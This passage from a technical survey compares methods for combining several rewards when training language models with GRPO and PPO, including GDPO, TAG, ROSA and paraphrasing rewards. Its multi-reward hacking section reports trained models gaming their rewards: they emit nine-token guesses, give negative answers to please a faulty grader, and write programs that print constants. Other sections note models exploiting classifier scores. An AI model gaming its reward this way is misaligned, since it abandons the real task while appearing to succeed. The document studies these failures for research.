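IPS-GRPO, the practical version, estimates the probabilities from the group of samples. If one correct answer appears six times in a group of eight and another appears twice, their scaled rewards are 1.33 and 4. GRPO's standardisation turns these into advantages of −0.58 and 1.73, so the update favours the rarer answer. IPS-GRPO applies the earlier rule of splitting credit equally within a class, but the credit is now proportional to quality. It needs a way to decide which outputs count as the same outcome. If every text in the group counts as different, each has the same frequency and the scaling has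 no effect. An outcome that never appears in the group can't benefit either.

Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with IPS-GRPO and with ordinary GRPO, both with a KL penalty, and compared them on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known set of valid answers. IPS-GRPO found 44% of the valid answers in causal inference, compared with 16% for GRPO. It found 90% compared with 32% in reconstructing block structures, and 61% compared with 10% in finding logical formulas. The gains depend on the settings. In causal inference, a group size of 4 gave only 18%. With their preferred lower limit on estimated probabilities, a group of 16 gave 44%, a group of 32 gave 26% and a group of 64 gave 42%.

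Their molecule results are harder to judge because much of the reported gain may come from a weak baseline. On the ALL-AMIDE task, they report 1,478 high-scoring molecules with IPS-GRPO and one with the REINVENT baseline, within a budget of 5,000 evaluations. But GX-Chen and colleagues used REINVENT on a task with the same name and found 100 such molecules after about 1,430 evaluations. Sinha and colleagues also say that their method does not apply directly to PPO with a learned value model, because updates there depend on value estimates instead of outcome frequencies.

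### Treating the reward as uncertain

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues point out that with one fixed reward function, some policy that always gives the same answer is optimal, so a varied policy can at best tie with it. Because a prompt often leaves open what the user wants, and a reward model only estimates what people like, they replace the single reward function with a probability distribution over several. Their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), samples n outputs, takes the best score in the set under each reward function, and averages these best scores.

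Both changes are necessary. Averaging the reward functions first gives a single reward again, and taking the best of n samples under one reward function still leaves a fixed answer optimal. Together, the changes reward variety. Suppose half of users want answer X and half want answer Y. The probability that at least one of two samples is the answer a user wants is 0.5 if the policy always writes X, and 0.75 if it writes each answer half the time.

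GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues consider m equally likely reward functions, each of which gives 1 to its own single correct output and 0 to everything else. They prove that the unique optimum splits the probability equally among the m correct outputs. This holds for any set size n of at least 2, although very large sets make the objective nearly flat around the optimum and slow learning. They also derive a formula for the shares when the reward functions have unequal probabilities. If 70% of users want X and 30% want Y, the best shares are also 70% and 30% for n = 2, but 57% and 43% for n = 4.

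Diversity can still make a single answer less likely to match what the user wants. If 70% of users want X and 30% want Y, a policy that samples X and Y in those proportions matches the user's wish with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 0.70 for a policy that always writes X. When all wishes are equally common, diversity doesn't lower this probability.

The experiments used ROSA's policy-gradient estimator instead of PPO's clipped update. In one experiment, four reward functions each rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems in a different length range. Ordinary policy-gradient training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall success rate. In another, eight automatic judges scored each answer, and either six, three or one of them had the correct solution. ROSA was more robust to the bad judges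 than training on the average score or on more cautious combinations of the scores.

The same idea could apply to the weights of a composite reward. If a designer can't say how much similarity should count against quality, the weight on similarity can be a random number between 0 and 1. The average weight is then 0.5, and a model trained in the ordinary way on that average would write paraphrase A every time and never B. With two samples per set, the ROSA objective gives A about two-thirds of the probability and B the rest. The published theorems don't cover this case because the rewards aren't just ones and zeros, but the calculation follows directly from the objective.

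## Controlled tests of whether training follows the chosen weights

Even when a weighted reward has a sensible optimum, training can lead to a different result. To measure the difference, researchers need a task whose main goal they can check, such as mathematics, programming or tool calling (writing commands for other software to carry out). They can check whether an answer is right, whether a program passes its tests, and whether a command matches the expected one. If a reward for short answers makes a model worse at mathematics, they can see the drop in its accuracy. A learned quality score would be weaker evidence, since the model may have found a way to exploit it.

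These tests mostly combine a correctness reward with a length or format reward, and none rewards diversity. The closest to a similarity reward is the correctness score for tool calls, which measures overlap with a reference answer. All the experiments use GRPO or a variant of it, except one on writing style, which uses PPO.

### Scale decides most of the effective weight

Suppose the outputs for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.02 in similarity and 2 in quality. The designer cares more about similarity, so she chooses weights of 0.7 for similarity and 0.3 for quality. The weighted spreads are 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for similarity and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for quality, so quality contributes about 43 times as much. To get a 7 to 3 balance, she would need a similarity weight of about 0.996.

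At the optimum derived earlier for PPO with β = 0.05, the similarity term matters little here. A typical similarity gap of 0.014 changes the relative probability of two outputs by a factor of 1.3, compared with about 160,000 for a typical quality gap of 0.6.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't fix the imbalance, because it divides the total reward, not each reward separately. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), the variances and covariances of three rewards add up to 15.55, and the third reward's variance accounts for 14.17 of that, or 91%. GRPO divides the total reward by the square root of 15.55, about 3.9, so the third reward's large variance also shrinks the contributions of the other two. *CorrGRPO* replaces the divisor with one based on correlations, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between the rewards.

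### Standardising each reward separately

A more direct remedy is to standardise each reward within the group before summing the rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proposed this after finding that GRPO tends to optimise one objective to the detriment of the others. It tested the method on simple choice problems, machine translation and instruction following, and reported more stable learning than with GRPO.

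*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason for the change. With two outputs per group and two pass-or-fail rewards, the outputs might total 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, although the better output in the second group passed both tests. GDPO standardises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results, which gives −0.71 and 0.71 for the first group and −1.41 and 1.41 for the second. It then standardises the sums over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

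With equal weights, GDPO gives zero advantages in another of Liu and colleagues' examples, although they state that the advantages would be non-zero. Three outputs score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no learning signal. The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the standardised scores also cancel under GDPO.

The tool-calling experiments used two small Qwen2.5 models, each trained five times with GRPO and five times with GDPO. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format with GRPO, compared with 32.8% and 80.7% with GDPO. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 39.2% accuracy with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO. Another test used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which, unlike standard GRPO, distinguishes reward totals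 of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. Accuracy was 29.3%, but none of the outputs had the correct format.

GDPO's advantage over GRPO isn't consistent across studies. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used the same training task with a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO scored 33.8% to GRPO's 32.6% on the smaller model, but 35.6% to GRPO's 36.3% on the larger one.

When each reward is standardised separately, the weights have to be applied afterwards. If a designer multiplies a reward by 0.3 and then standardises it, the 0.3 cancels. *RVPO* (2026) describes this problem in a checklist for medical answers, where essential criteria had a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3. The software applied these weights before standardisation, so they had no effect on pass-or-fail criteria. Weights applied after standardisation do have an effect, but they brought no clear gain in a single exploratory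 run.

GDPO can amplify noise when a reward barely varies. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect multiplies each raw reward by w/σ, where σ is the reward's standard deviation for that prompt. In the example above, the multipliers become 0.7/0.02 = 35 for similarity and 0.3/2 = 0.15 for quality, so a similarity gain of 0.02 counts as much as 4.7 points of quality. This is what the designer asked for if the 0.02 is meaningful, but if it is noise in an embedding score, most of the weight goes to noise. With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of four, σ is always 0.50 or 0.58 when it isn't zero, so the tests on mathematics and format provide little evidence about this problem.

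Correlation between rewards changes the effective weights too. When standardised rewards are added, the covariance of the total with reward k is

w_k + Σ w_j · ρ_jk, summed over the other rewards j,

where ρ_jk is the correlation between rewards j and k. If correctness has a weight of 1.0, length has 0.3, and their correlation is 0.5, then length has a covariance of 0.8 with the total. Much of what the length reward seems to contribute is really correctness, and the reverse.

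Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove this overlap by transforming the rewards so that they no longer correlate. On tool calling, their method achieved a training reward 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly lower. The transformation can also reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted a > b, the policy learns to lower the second one whenever their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1.0 and 0.3. This happened in a mathematics run where the two rewards were nearly identical, and the format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They note that no correction is needed if the designer means the weights to apply to the raw scores.

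### A weight sweep on mathematics problems

Liu and colleagues tested whether changing a reward's weight changes a model's behaviour. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, on 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps, with 16 outputs per problem. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four length weights.

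They then repeated the sweep with a quality gate, which gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. The table shows results on AIME 2024, which has 30 hard competition problems. Each cell lists accuracy, then the share of answers longer than 4,000 tokens. Before this training, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were longer than 4,000 tokens.

| Length weight | GRPO, no gate | GDPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, gate |
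|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the length weight barely changed answer length. Even at a quarter of the original weight, fewer than 5% of answers exceeded the length limit. With the gate and GRPO, each cut in the weight produced longer answers. Liu and colleagues describe the change under gated GDPO as steady too, but nearly all of it occurs as the weight falls from 1.0 to 0.75, and the over-length rate barely changes after that. The accuracy differences are less certain than the length differences because a single AIME problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

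A simple example suggests why the ungated weight mattered so little. Suppose long solutions to a hard problem are right 20% of the time and short ones 5%. At a length weight of 0.25, the average reward is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 for a short attempt and 0.20 for a long one, so even the lowest weight in the sweep favours short attempts. With the gate, the average reward for a short attempt is 0.05 × 1.25 = 0.06 at the same weight and only 0.10 at a weight of 1, so long attempts have the higher reward at any weight up to 1.

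The weight matters on problems of medium difficulty. If long solutions are right 60% of the time and short ones 40%, the ungated reward favours short attempts at every weight in the sweep, while the gated reward favours them only at weights above 0.5. With the gate, the choice of weight between 0.25 and 1 therefore affects whether the reward favours short or long attempts.

GRPO's standardisation further reduces the effect of ungated weights. If every answer in a group is wrong, each total reward is either 0 or the length weight w, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels w. A length weight of 0.01 would then push toward short answers as hard as a weight of 1. GDPO avoids this cancellation by applying the weight after standardising each reward. Its ungated results were still almost as flat across weights, which suggests that the length reward was too easy to earn.

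The training curves fit this explanation. In ungated runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more with GDPO than with GRPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. With the gate, the 7-billion-parameter model's correctness dipped only slightly at the start.

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code, with rewards for passing tests, for short answers that passed every test, and for code that ran without errors. On the CodeContests benchmark, both methods passed 65.6% of test cases. GDPO produced fewer over-length answers (15.8% against 19.3%) and fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile (2.5% against 3.9%).

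### When the easier reward takes over

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found much worse failures. They begin with a simple model of a single prompt, with a main reward such as correctness and an added reward such as brevity. Both are pass or fail. The policy picks one of three actions:

| Action | Earns both | Main reward only | Added reward only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
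| Do nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pursue the added reward | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Pursue the main reward | η | (1 − η)·ρ | 0 | (1 − η)·(1 − ρ) |

Here η is the chance that one output satisfies both goals, and ρ is the chance that an attempt at the main goal succeeds when the output doesn't satisfy both. A policy that pursues the added reward always gets it, but one that pursues the main reward may not.

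Their theorem covers every symmetric rule that scores one success higher than none and two successes at least as high as one. A symmetric rule gives the same score for success on either reward alone. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually puts all probability on pursuing the added reward, whatever policy it starts from.

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, pursuing the added reward earns a total of 1.10 on average, and pursuing the main reward earns 1.01. One simulation began with a 45% probability of pursuing the main reward and a 5% probability of pursuing the added one. The probability of pursuing the main reward rose for a while, but after about 10,000 updates the policy pursued the added reward more than 99% of the time.

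The easier action has the higher average total by assumption, so an ordinary policy gradient would also choose it. The proof also shows that neither GRPO's standardisation nor a good starting policy prevents the takeover. It assumes average updates without sampling noise, clipping or a KL penalty. The takeover can be slow when both goals are often compatible. At η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, one starting point needed a million updates.

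Choosing the easier action is reward hacking only if the designer wanted something else. If only the main reward matters to the designer, the choice is reward hacking whenever ρ > 0. If the designer's true preference is w_P times the main reward plus w_A times the added one, it is reward hacking when ρ·w_P > w_A. With w_P = 0.9 and w_A = 0.1, this condition holds at ρ = 0.9 (0.81 > 0.1) but fails at ρ = 0.1 (0.09 < 0.1), where pursuing the easy reward is the better policy by the designer's own standard.

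In the model, reducing the weight on the added reward helps, but no weight works on every prompt. An ordinary policy gradient favours the main goal as long as the ratio of the added weight to the main weight is below ρ. Under GRPO with η = 0, the highest safe ratio is 0.88 at ρ = 0.7. At ρ = 0.3, it is 0.21 from one starting policy, but from another even a ratio of 0.001 fails. The cause is the cancellation in groups with no correct answer, which are common on hard prompts.

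#### Experiments with language models

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO and its variants on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. They cut answers off at 512 tokens and, in the main comparisons, used no KL penalty. One setting added a reward for answers under 200 tokens. Another added a reward for negative final answers, to imitate a faulty grader, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative.

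The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right:

| Training reward | Brevity, 4B: pass@4 | Brevity, 4B: mean tokens | Negative answer, 4B: pass@4 | Negative answer, 1.7B: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.040 |
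| Separate standardisation (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| Constraint on the added reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Payment only for meeting both goals | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.387 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.494 |

The nine-token answers contained only the answer template and a guessed number. In the other setting, the equal-weight models gave negative answers nearly every time, often after a few lines that looked like reasoning. A weight of 0.1 on the added reward prevented this in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smaller one, so a weight that works for one model can fail for another.

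The constraint failed. It raised the weight on the added reward while fewer than half the outputs earned it, and lowered the weight once more than half did. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps of the share passing one half, and from then on the run rewarded only correctness. By that point the 4-billion-parameter model was writing nine-token guesses, and it never went back to working out solutions.

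Adding a KL penalty didn't make the equal-weight reward work either, at the two strengths Li and colleagues tested. With the brevity reward and β = 0.01, the 4-billion-parameter model still collapsed to guessing, and 20% of its single attempts were correct, compared with 50% after correctness-only training. With β = 1, it hardly learned and finished at 5%, about where it started.

The programming tests had similar results. One added reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, and another was for programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. With equal weights, some programs printed a constant without reading the input, and under the 3-millisecond reward most exited immediately. For the 4-billion-parameter model, pass@4 fell from 0.593 with correctness alone to 0.350 with the 60-millisecond reward and 0.108 with the 3-millisecond reward.

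#### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), multiplies the main reward by a bonus for the added one:

R = R_P · (1 + λ·R_A) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer receives 0 regardless of length, a correct long answer receives 0.5, and a correct short answer receives 1. Under GRPO, this reward is equivalent to Liu and colleagues' quality gate with a length weight of λ, because standardisation removes the constant 1 + λ. The two papers therefore tested the same gate on different tasks. Correct answers must receive some reward even when they are long. When the rule rewarded only answers that met both goals, correct long answers received nothing and the models learned to guess.

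In the simple model, Li and colleagues prove that TAG leads the policy to pursue the main reward for any λ > 0, provided ρ > 0 and η < 1. In practice, the 4-billion model's answers were 44% shorter than with correctness-only training, but its pass@4 was still slightly lower, at 0.581 instead of 0.634. The value of λ made only a modest difference. On the smaller model, raising it from 0.25 to 4 changed the share of short answers from 53% to 61%, with a dip to 43% in between, while accuracy stayed between 25% and 28%.

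TAG also has a way to choose the main reward. The software trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and measures how far each copy moves from the starting model, in KL divergence per token. The reward that moves the model least becomes the gate. This method picked correctness in every test, because the easy rewards led to outputs that the starting model would almost never produce. But a small shift doesn't prove that a reward measures the right thing, and a designer who already knows the main goal can skip this step.

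### Why the two sets of results differ

Standardising each reward separately gave good results with a length reward in Liu and colleagues' experiments but failed completely in Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO instead of GDPO, but the methods differ mainly in GDPO's final standardisation over the batch. That step rescales every advantage by the same factor, so it probably doesn't explain the different results.

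The difficulty of earning both rewards at once is a better explanation. DeepSeek-R1-7B already solved 94% of the problems in MATH, an easier benchmark than AIME, and kept 74% of its answers within the 4,000-token limit. Qwen3-4B initially got only 5% of single attempts right on its training task, and only 1% of its answers were under 200 tokens. The 512-token cutoff probably caused much of this low accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before training, it got 5% right with that cutoff and 54% with a cutoff of 4,096 tokens.

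The simple model fits this explanation. The theorem doesn't cover separate standardisation, so Li and colleagues simulated it. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, the policy moved away from the main reward when η was below 0.18. Above that value, the result depended on where the policy started. Separate standardisation can therefore protect the main goal when outputs often meet both goals, which is much more likely with a 4,000-token limit than with a 200-token one.

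The larger, 30-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. After training with the higher cutoff and a 512-token brevity target, it had 58% accuracy with equal weights, compared with 71% for correctness alone and 66% for TAG. But when the added reward favored negative answers, equal weights still reduced its accuracy to 4%. Liu and colleagues did not test a reward that conflicted with nearly every correct answer.

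The KL penalty probably had little effect. Liu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0005, and Li and colleagues saw no benefit at 0.01. Their results are also more similar than the headline numbers. Even with GDPO, the ungated length reward lowered AIME accuracy from 55.4% to 53.1% at equal weights, and both groups got better results with the gate.

### Similarity and diversity as the added rewards

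The same arithmetic of scale applies to similarity and diversity, and so does GRPO's cancellation of weights. If all the outputs for a prompt have the same quality score, even a small weight on diversity can control the whole update. This is less common with a learned quality score than with a pass-or-fail check, because learned scores nearly always differ a little. Those small differences create the opposite problem, since dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise. This concern is also why DARLING, a method for rewarding quality and diversity in text, drops the division.

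The takeover results also apply when the added reward is easier to earn than the main one. Diversity is often easier to earn, because random text differs from everything else. But a policy can't earn it by repeating one shortcut, as the brevity models did with their nine-token guesses. It would have to produce many different kinds of bad output. Similarity to a source is easy to earn because the policy can copy the source. Similarity to a hidden reference example is harder, and may be harder to earn than a good quality score, in which case quality would take over.

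Similarity and diversity also tend to conflict more than correctness and format do. Across the three paraphrases in the earlier example, the correlation between similarity and diversity is −0.97. If both are standardised and weighted 0.7 for similarity and 0.3 for diversity, the covariance of diversity with the total reward is 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.97, or about −0.38. The update then lowers diversity, although its positive weight would suggest an increase.

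A gate is also less reliable when correctness can't be checked. In mathematics, software can check whether an answer is right. For a paraphrase or a picture, the gate would need a threshold on a learned score, and training could push outputs just over that threshold without making them better. The mathematics results support putting quality first, but they don't show where to set the threshold.

### Weights that change during training

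If one reward is easy to learn and another is hard, fixed weights may suit only part of a training run. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (de Langis, Koo and Kang, 2024), an early attempt to adjust the weights automatically, used PPO to train Llama 2 7B to continue texts in two styles at once, such as negative and informal. A classifier scored each style.

Each style's weight is proportional to the size of the gradient of its classifier's loss, which is large when the text misses that style. With a two-way classifier, the gradient's size is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the text has the target style. If a text has p = 0.9 for negative and p = 0.3 for informal, the weights are 0.125 and 0.875, so most of the reward depends on making it informal. The exact method is uncertain because the paper gives two different formulas for the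 final reward, and in one of them the reward falls as the classifier's score rises above 0.5.

For the negative and informal combination, the results were:

| Reward | Texts with both styles | Perplexity | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier probabilities | 38.5% | 76.6 | 0.28 |
| Raw classifier scores | 52.7% | 98.9 | 0.16 |
| +1 or −1 for each style | 56.8% | 32.3 | 0.28 |
| Changing weights | 60.3% | 31.5 | 0.17 |

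Most of the improvement over raw scores came from giving a reward of +1 or −1 for each style, which puts the rewards on the same scale with fixed weights. Changing the weights added 3.5 percentage points and reduced repetition. For negative and formal texts, the fixed +1 or −1 reward scored about 10 points higher on formality, while the changing weights scored about 8 points higher on negativity. Human judges preferred the changing weights to raw scores on both style and naturalness, but they didn't compare them with the fixed reward.

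The KL penalty was much stronger than in the GRPO experiments. De Langis and colleagues tried starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, let the software adjust them during training, and discarded runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20. In their experience, larger divergences came with repetitive text that exploited the classifiers. The penalty made rare combinations harder to learn, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Training raised the share of texts that were both negative and formal from 7% in the original model to 38%, and the share that were both positive and formal from 35% to 70%.

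SAW, or stage-aware weighting, applies a similar idea to GRPO and GDPO without using gradients. It weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation over the batch (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A reward that nearly every output already earns has a high mean and a small spread, so its weight falls. Designers can multiply these weights by fixed ones to reflect their priorities.

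He and colleagues designed this so that noise in a reward the model has already learned does not outweigh a reward it is still learning. In their GRPO example, one reward varies by 0.03 around a value near 1, while another has just begun to separate good outputs from bad by a similar amount. The noise cancels the useful signal for the best output and gives another output the highest advantage. In their GDPO example, standardising each reward separately turns noise of 0.05 into an advantage of 1.41, nearly as large as the 1.73 from the real signal.

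The measured gains from SAW were small. On tool calling, it raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% on the 1.5-billion model and from 36.3% to 36.4% on the 3-billion model. GDPO's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 34.0% on the smaller model and from 35.6% to 36.6% on the larger one. These are averages over four evaluations, which don't measure how much results vary between training runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, scored from 0 to 20 for quality and conciseness, SAW raised GRPO's score from 18.2 to 18.8 and GDPO's from 18.8 to 19.1. The same language model scored the summaries in training and in evaluation, so some of that gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. SAW's main advantage over a gradient-based method was speed. It added less than 3% to training time, while the gradient-based method added about 160% to 190%.

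In the tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps and format improved only later, so a designer can't safely fix a schedule in advance by assuming that format will improve first.

SAW would need care with similarity scores, because the coefficient of variation depends on where a scale's zero is. If cosine similarities average 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and quality scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, the coefficients are 0.024 and 0.4, so similarity gets only 6% of the weight. This low weight would make sense if the model had already learned to match the reference, but some embedding models give high cosines even to unrelated texts. He et al. acknowledge that shifting a reward's scale changes its coefficient, and they tested SAW only with two rewards and not with PPO.

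*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also adjusts weights for saturation, and without that adjustment its method is GDPO. Image generators also allow schedules that vary the weights over the denoising steps of a single image.

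## Text experiments that reward similarity to a source or reference

Paraphrasing needs all three reward terms because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning of its source, reads well and uses different words. These goals conflict. An exact copy keeps the meaning and reads as well as the source but changes no words, while a sentence about something else can use very different words because it doesn't have to keep the meaning.

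### A paraphrasing reward, term by term

Siddique, Oymak and Hristidis (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a paraphrasing model without any example paraphrases. Their system, PUP (Progressive Unsupervised Paraphrasing), gives a paraphrase Y of a source sentence X the reward

r(X, Y) = α·r_Sim(X, Y) + β·r_F(Y) + γ·r_D(X, Y),

where each term runs from 0 to 1. The similarity term r_Sim is the cosine between embeddings of the two sentences. The fluency term r_F comes from a classifier that learned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The diversity term r_D is 1 minus the BLEU score of the paraphrase against the source, averaged over single words and word pairs. It therefore measures difference from the source and doesn't discourage repetition.

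The weights are α = 0.4, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.3. Three further rules set terms to zero:

- Similarity counts only if it lies between 0.3 and 0.98.
- Fluency counts only if it is at least 0.3.
- Diversity counts only if similarity and fluency are both at least 0.3.

Siddique and colleagues chose the weights and thresholds on validation questions from the website Quora, then used the same values on three other datasets.

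The upper limit of 0.98 on similarity discourages copying. Without it, a fluent exact copy would earn 0.4 for similarity and 0.3 for fluency, a total of 0.70. The best rival method averaged 0.56, so a model could have beaten it simply by copying. With the limit, the copy earns only the 0.30 for fluency, the same as a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject.

A near copy can score almost as well as a real paraphrase. Suppose the model replaces one word in the middle of a ten-word sentence and the cosine drops to 0.97. The diversity term is then about 0.16, and the total reward is 0.39 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.74. PUP's average after training was 0.77.

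A one-word change can also alter the meaning. Siddique and colleagues show what two older methods produced from "which is the best shampoo for dandruff". One changed "dandruff" to "sciatica" and the other to "oily skin". PUP produced "what are the proper shampoos for dandruff".

PUP predates the use of PPO for this task. Siddique and colleagues used a plain policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient of a sentence's log probability by the sentence's total reward, without clipping or a KL penalty. The policy, a small recurrent network, first imitated the outputs of another generator. It then generated the end of each sentence itself, adding one word per epoch, and finally trained entirely on its own samples. In ablations, the reward stayed low without the imitation phase, and training broke down without the gradual handover. No experiment removed a reward term or changed a weight, so the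 results can't show whether the anti-copying rule or the 0.4/0.3/0.3 weighting made a difference.

Three human raters scored each of 300 paraphrases from 1 to 5. The table compares PUP with UPSA, the best of the older methods. UPSA edits a sentence by random search.

| Quality | UPSA, reward score | PUP, reward score | UPSA, human rating | PUP, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.68 | 0.81 | 3.89 | 4.09 |
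| Fluency | 0.72 | 0.95 | 4.35 | 4.42 |
| Difference from source | 0.25 | 0.53 | 2.96 | 3.27 |

PUP leads on every measure, but its lead is much smaller with human raters. In fluency, it leads by 23% of the classifier's scale and about 2% of the raters' scale. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that the model partly learned to produce what the classifier scores highly.

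Another way to discourage copying is to reward overlap only on the words that should stay the same. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, did this for style transfer, such as turning a negative review into a positive one. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with weights of 2.0 for style, 1.0 for overlap and 0.5 for fluency, which they set "heuristically". A style classifier picks out the words that carry the style, and only the remaining words receive the overlap reward. If "the pizza was rather bland" becomes "the pizza was quite delicious", the model loses no reward for the word "delicious" itself. But the overlap reward for "was" also depends on the phrases around it, so it drops from 1 for an exact copy to 0.2 here, and some pressure to copy remains.

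### PPO on an average of four scores

In *Unsupervised Contextual Paraphrase Generation using Lexical Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Garg, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) used PPO to optimize a similar reward. Their task was to reword customer-support agents' standard replies in food-delivery chats. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 for 400 steps, with a KL penalty like that of Ziegler and colleagues.

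The reward was the average of four scores, each with a nominal weight of 0.25 and no threshold: BERTScore similarity to the agent's actual reply, fit with the conversation, 1 minus BLEU against the agent's reply, and grammatical fluency. Two raters also scored 200 samples on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Quality | Score before PPO | Score after PPO | Rating before PPO | Rating after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
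| Similarity to the agent's reply | 0.732 | 0.671 | 3.55 | 3.74 |
| Fit with the conversation | 0.731 | 0.726 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| Difference from the agent's reply | 0.560 | 0.742 | 3.37 | 3.83 |
| Fluency | 0.867 | 0.873 | 4.60 | 4.44 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.753 | 3.85 | 4.00 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the reward came from using different words. Similarity fell by 0.061 while difference rose by 0.182, which increased the reward because the two had equal weights. Similarity would have needed about three times the weight of difference to cancel this gain.

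An average also gives a lot of credit to irrelevant text. GPT-2 without fine-tuning wrote fluent replies that had little to do with the conversation. Its similarity score was only 0.268, but its difference score was 0.954, and its average was 0.660. If the difference term had counted only for relevant replies, as in PUP, the average would have been about 0.42.

The raters agreed only partly with the automatic scores, although Garg and colleagues conclude that the two agreed. Both ranked the PPO-trained model first. However, a version that saw only the conversation had a higher automatic average than the model before PPO (0.744 against 0.722), while the raters scored it lower (3.56 against 3.85). Similarity fell on BERTScore but rose in the raters' scores, and fluency rose slightly on the classifier but fell in the raters' scores. Individual ratings varied widely, so the smaller differences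 could be due to chance.

### Meaning as a gate and diversity as a rank

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed both the similarity and diversity terms. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to paraphrase factual questions so that a second model, which had answered the original correctly, gets the paraphrase wrong. Such paraphrases are useful for testing question-answering models and making them more reliable.

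The policy can no longer trade similarity for other rewards, because a paraphrase gets zero reward if DeepSeek-V3, a larger language model, decides that its meaning differs from the source's. A paraphrase that passes gets 1 plus a diversity reward. To calculate the diversity reward, the software measures how much each valid paraphrase resembles the other valid ones in its group, using the average of Self-BLEU and embedding similarity. It then ranks them and assigns evenly spaced rewards from 0 for the least distinctive to 1 for the most distinctive.

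Ranking removes the problem of scale, since the diversity reward always spans 0 to 1. But it discards the size of the differences, so eight nearly identical paraphrases get the same set of rewards as eight very different ones.

Under GRPO, the balance between meaning and diversity also shifts as the model improves. If four paraphrases in a group of eight pass the gate, the failures get advantages of −0.94 and the valid ones get 0.31 to 1.57, so the update favours every valid paraphrase. If all eight pass, the advantages run from −1.53 to 1.53 and depend only on the ranking. Lowering the diversity coefficient would not change these advantages, because GRPO's standardisation cancels the coefficient when all eight pass.

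The average rank among valid paraphrases is always 0.5, however varied they are, so the average reward is about 1.5 times the share that pass the gate. During the first stage of training, the reward rose from about 0.4 to above 1.2, which corresponds to a pass rate rising from roughly 27% to 80%. The reward curve would have looked the same if the paraphrases had become less varied, so developers who use a ranked reward need to track diversity separately.

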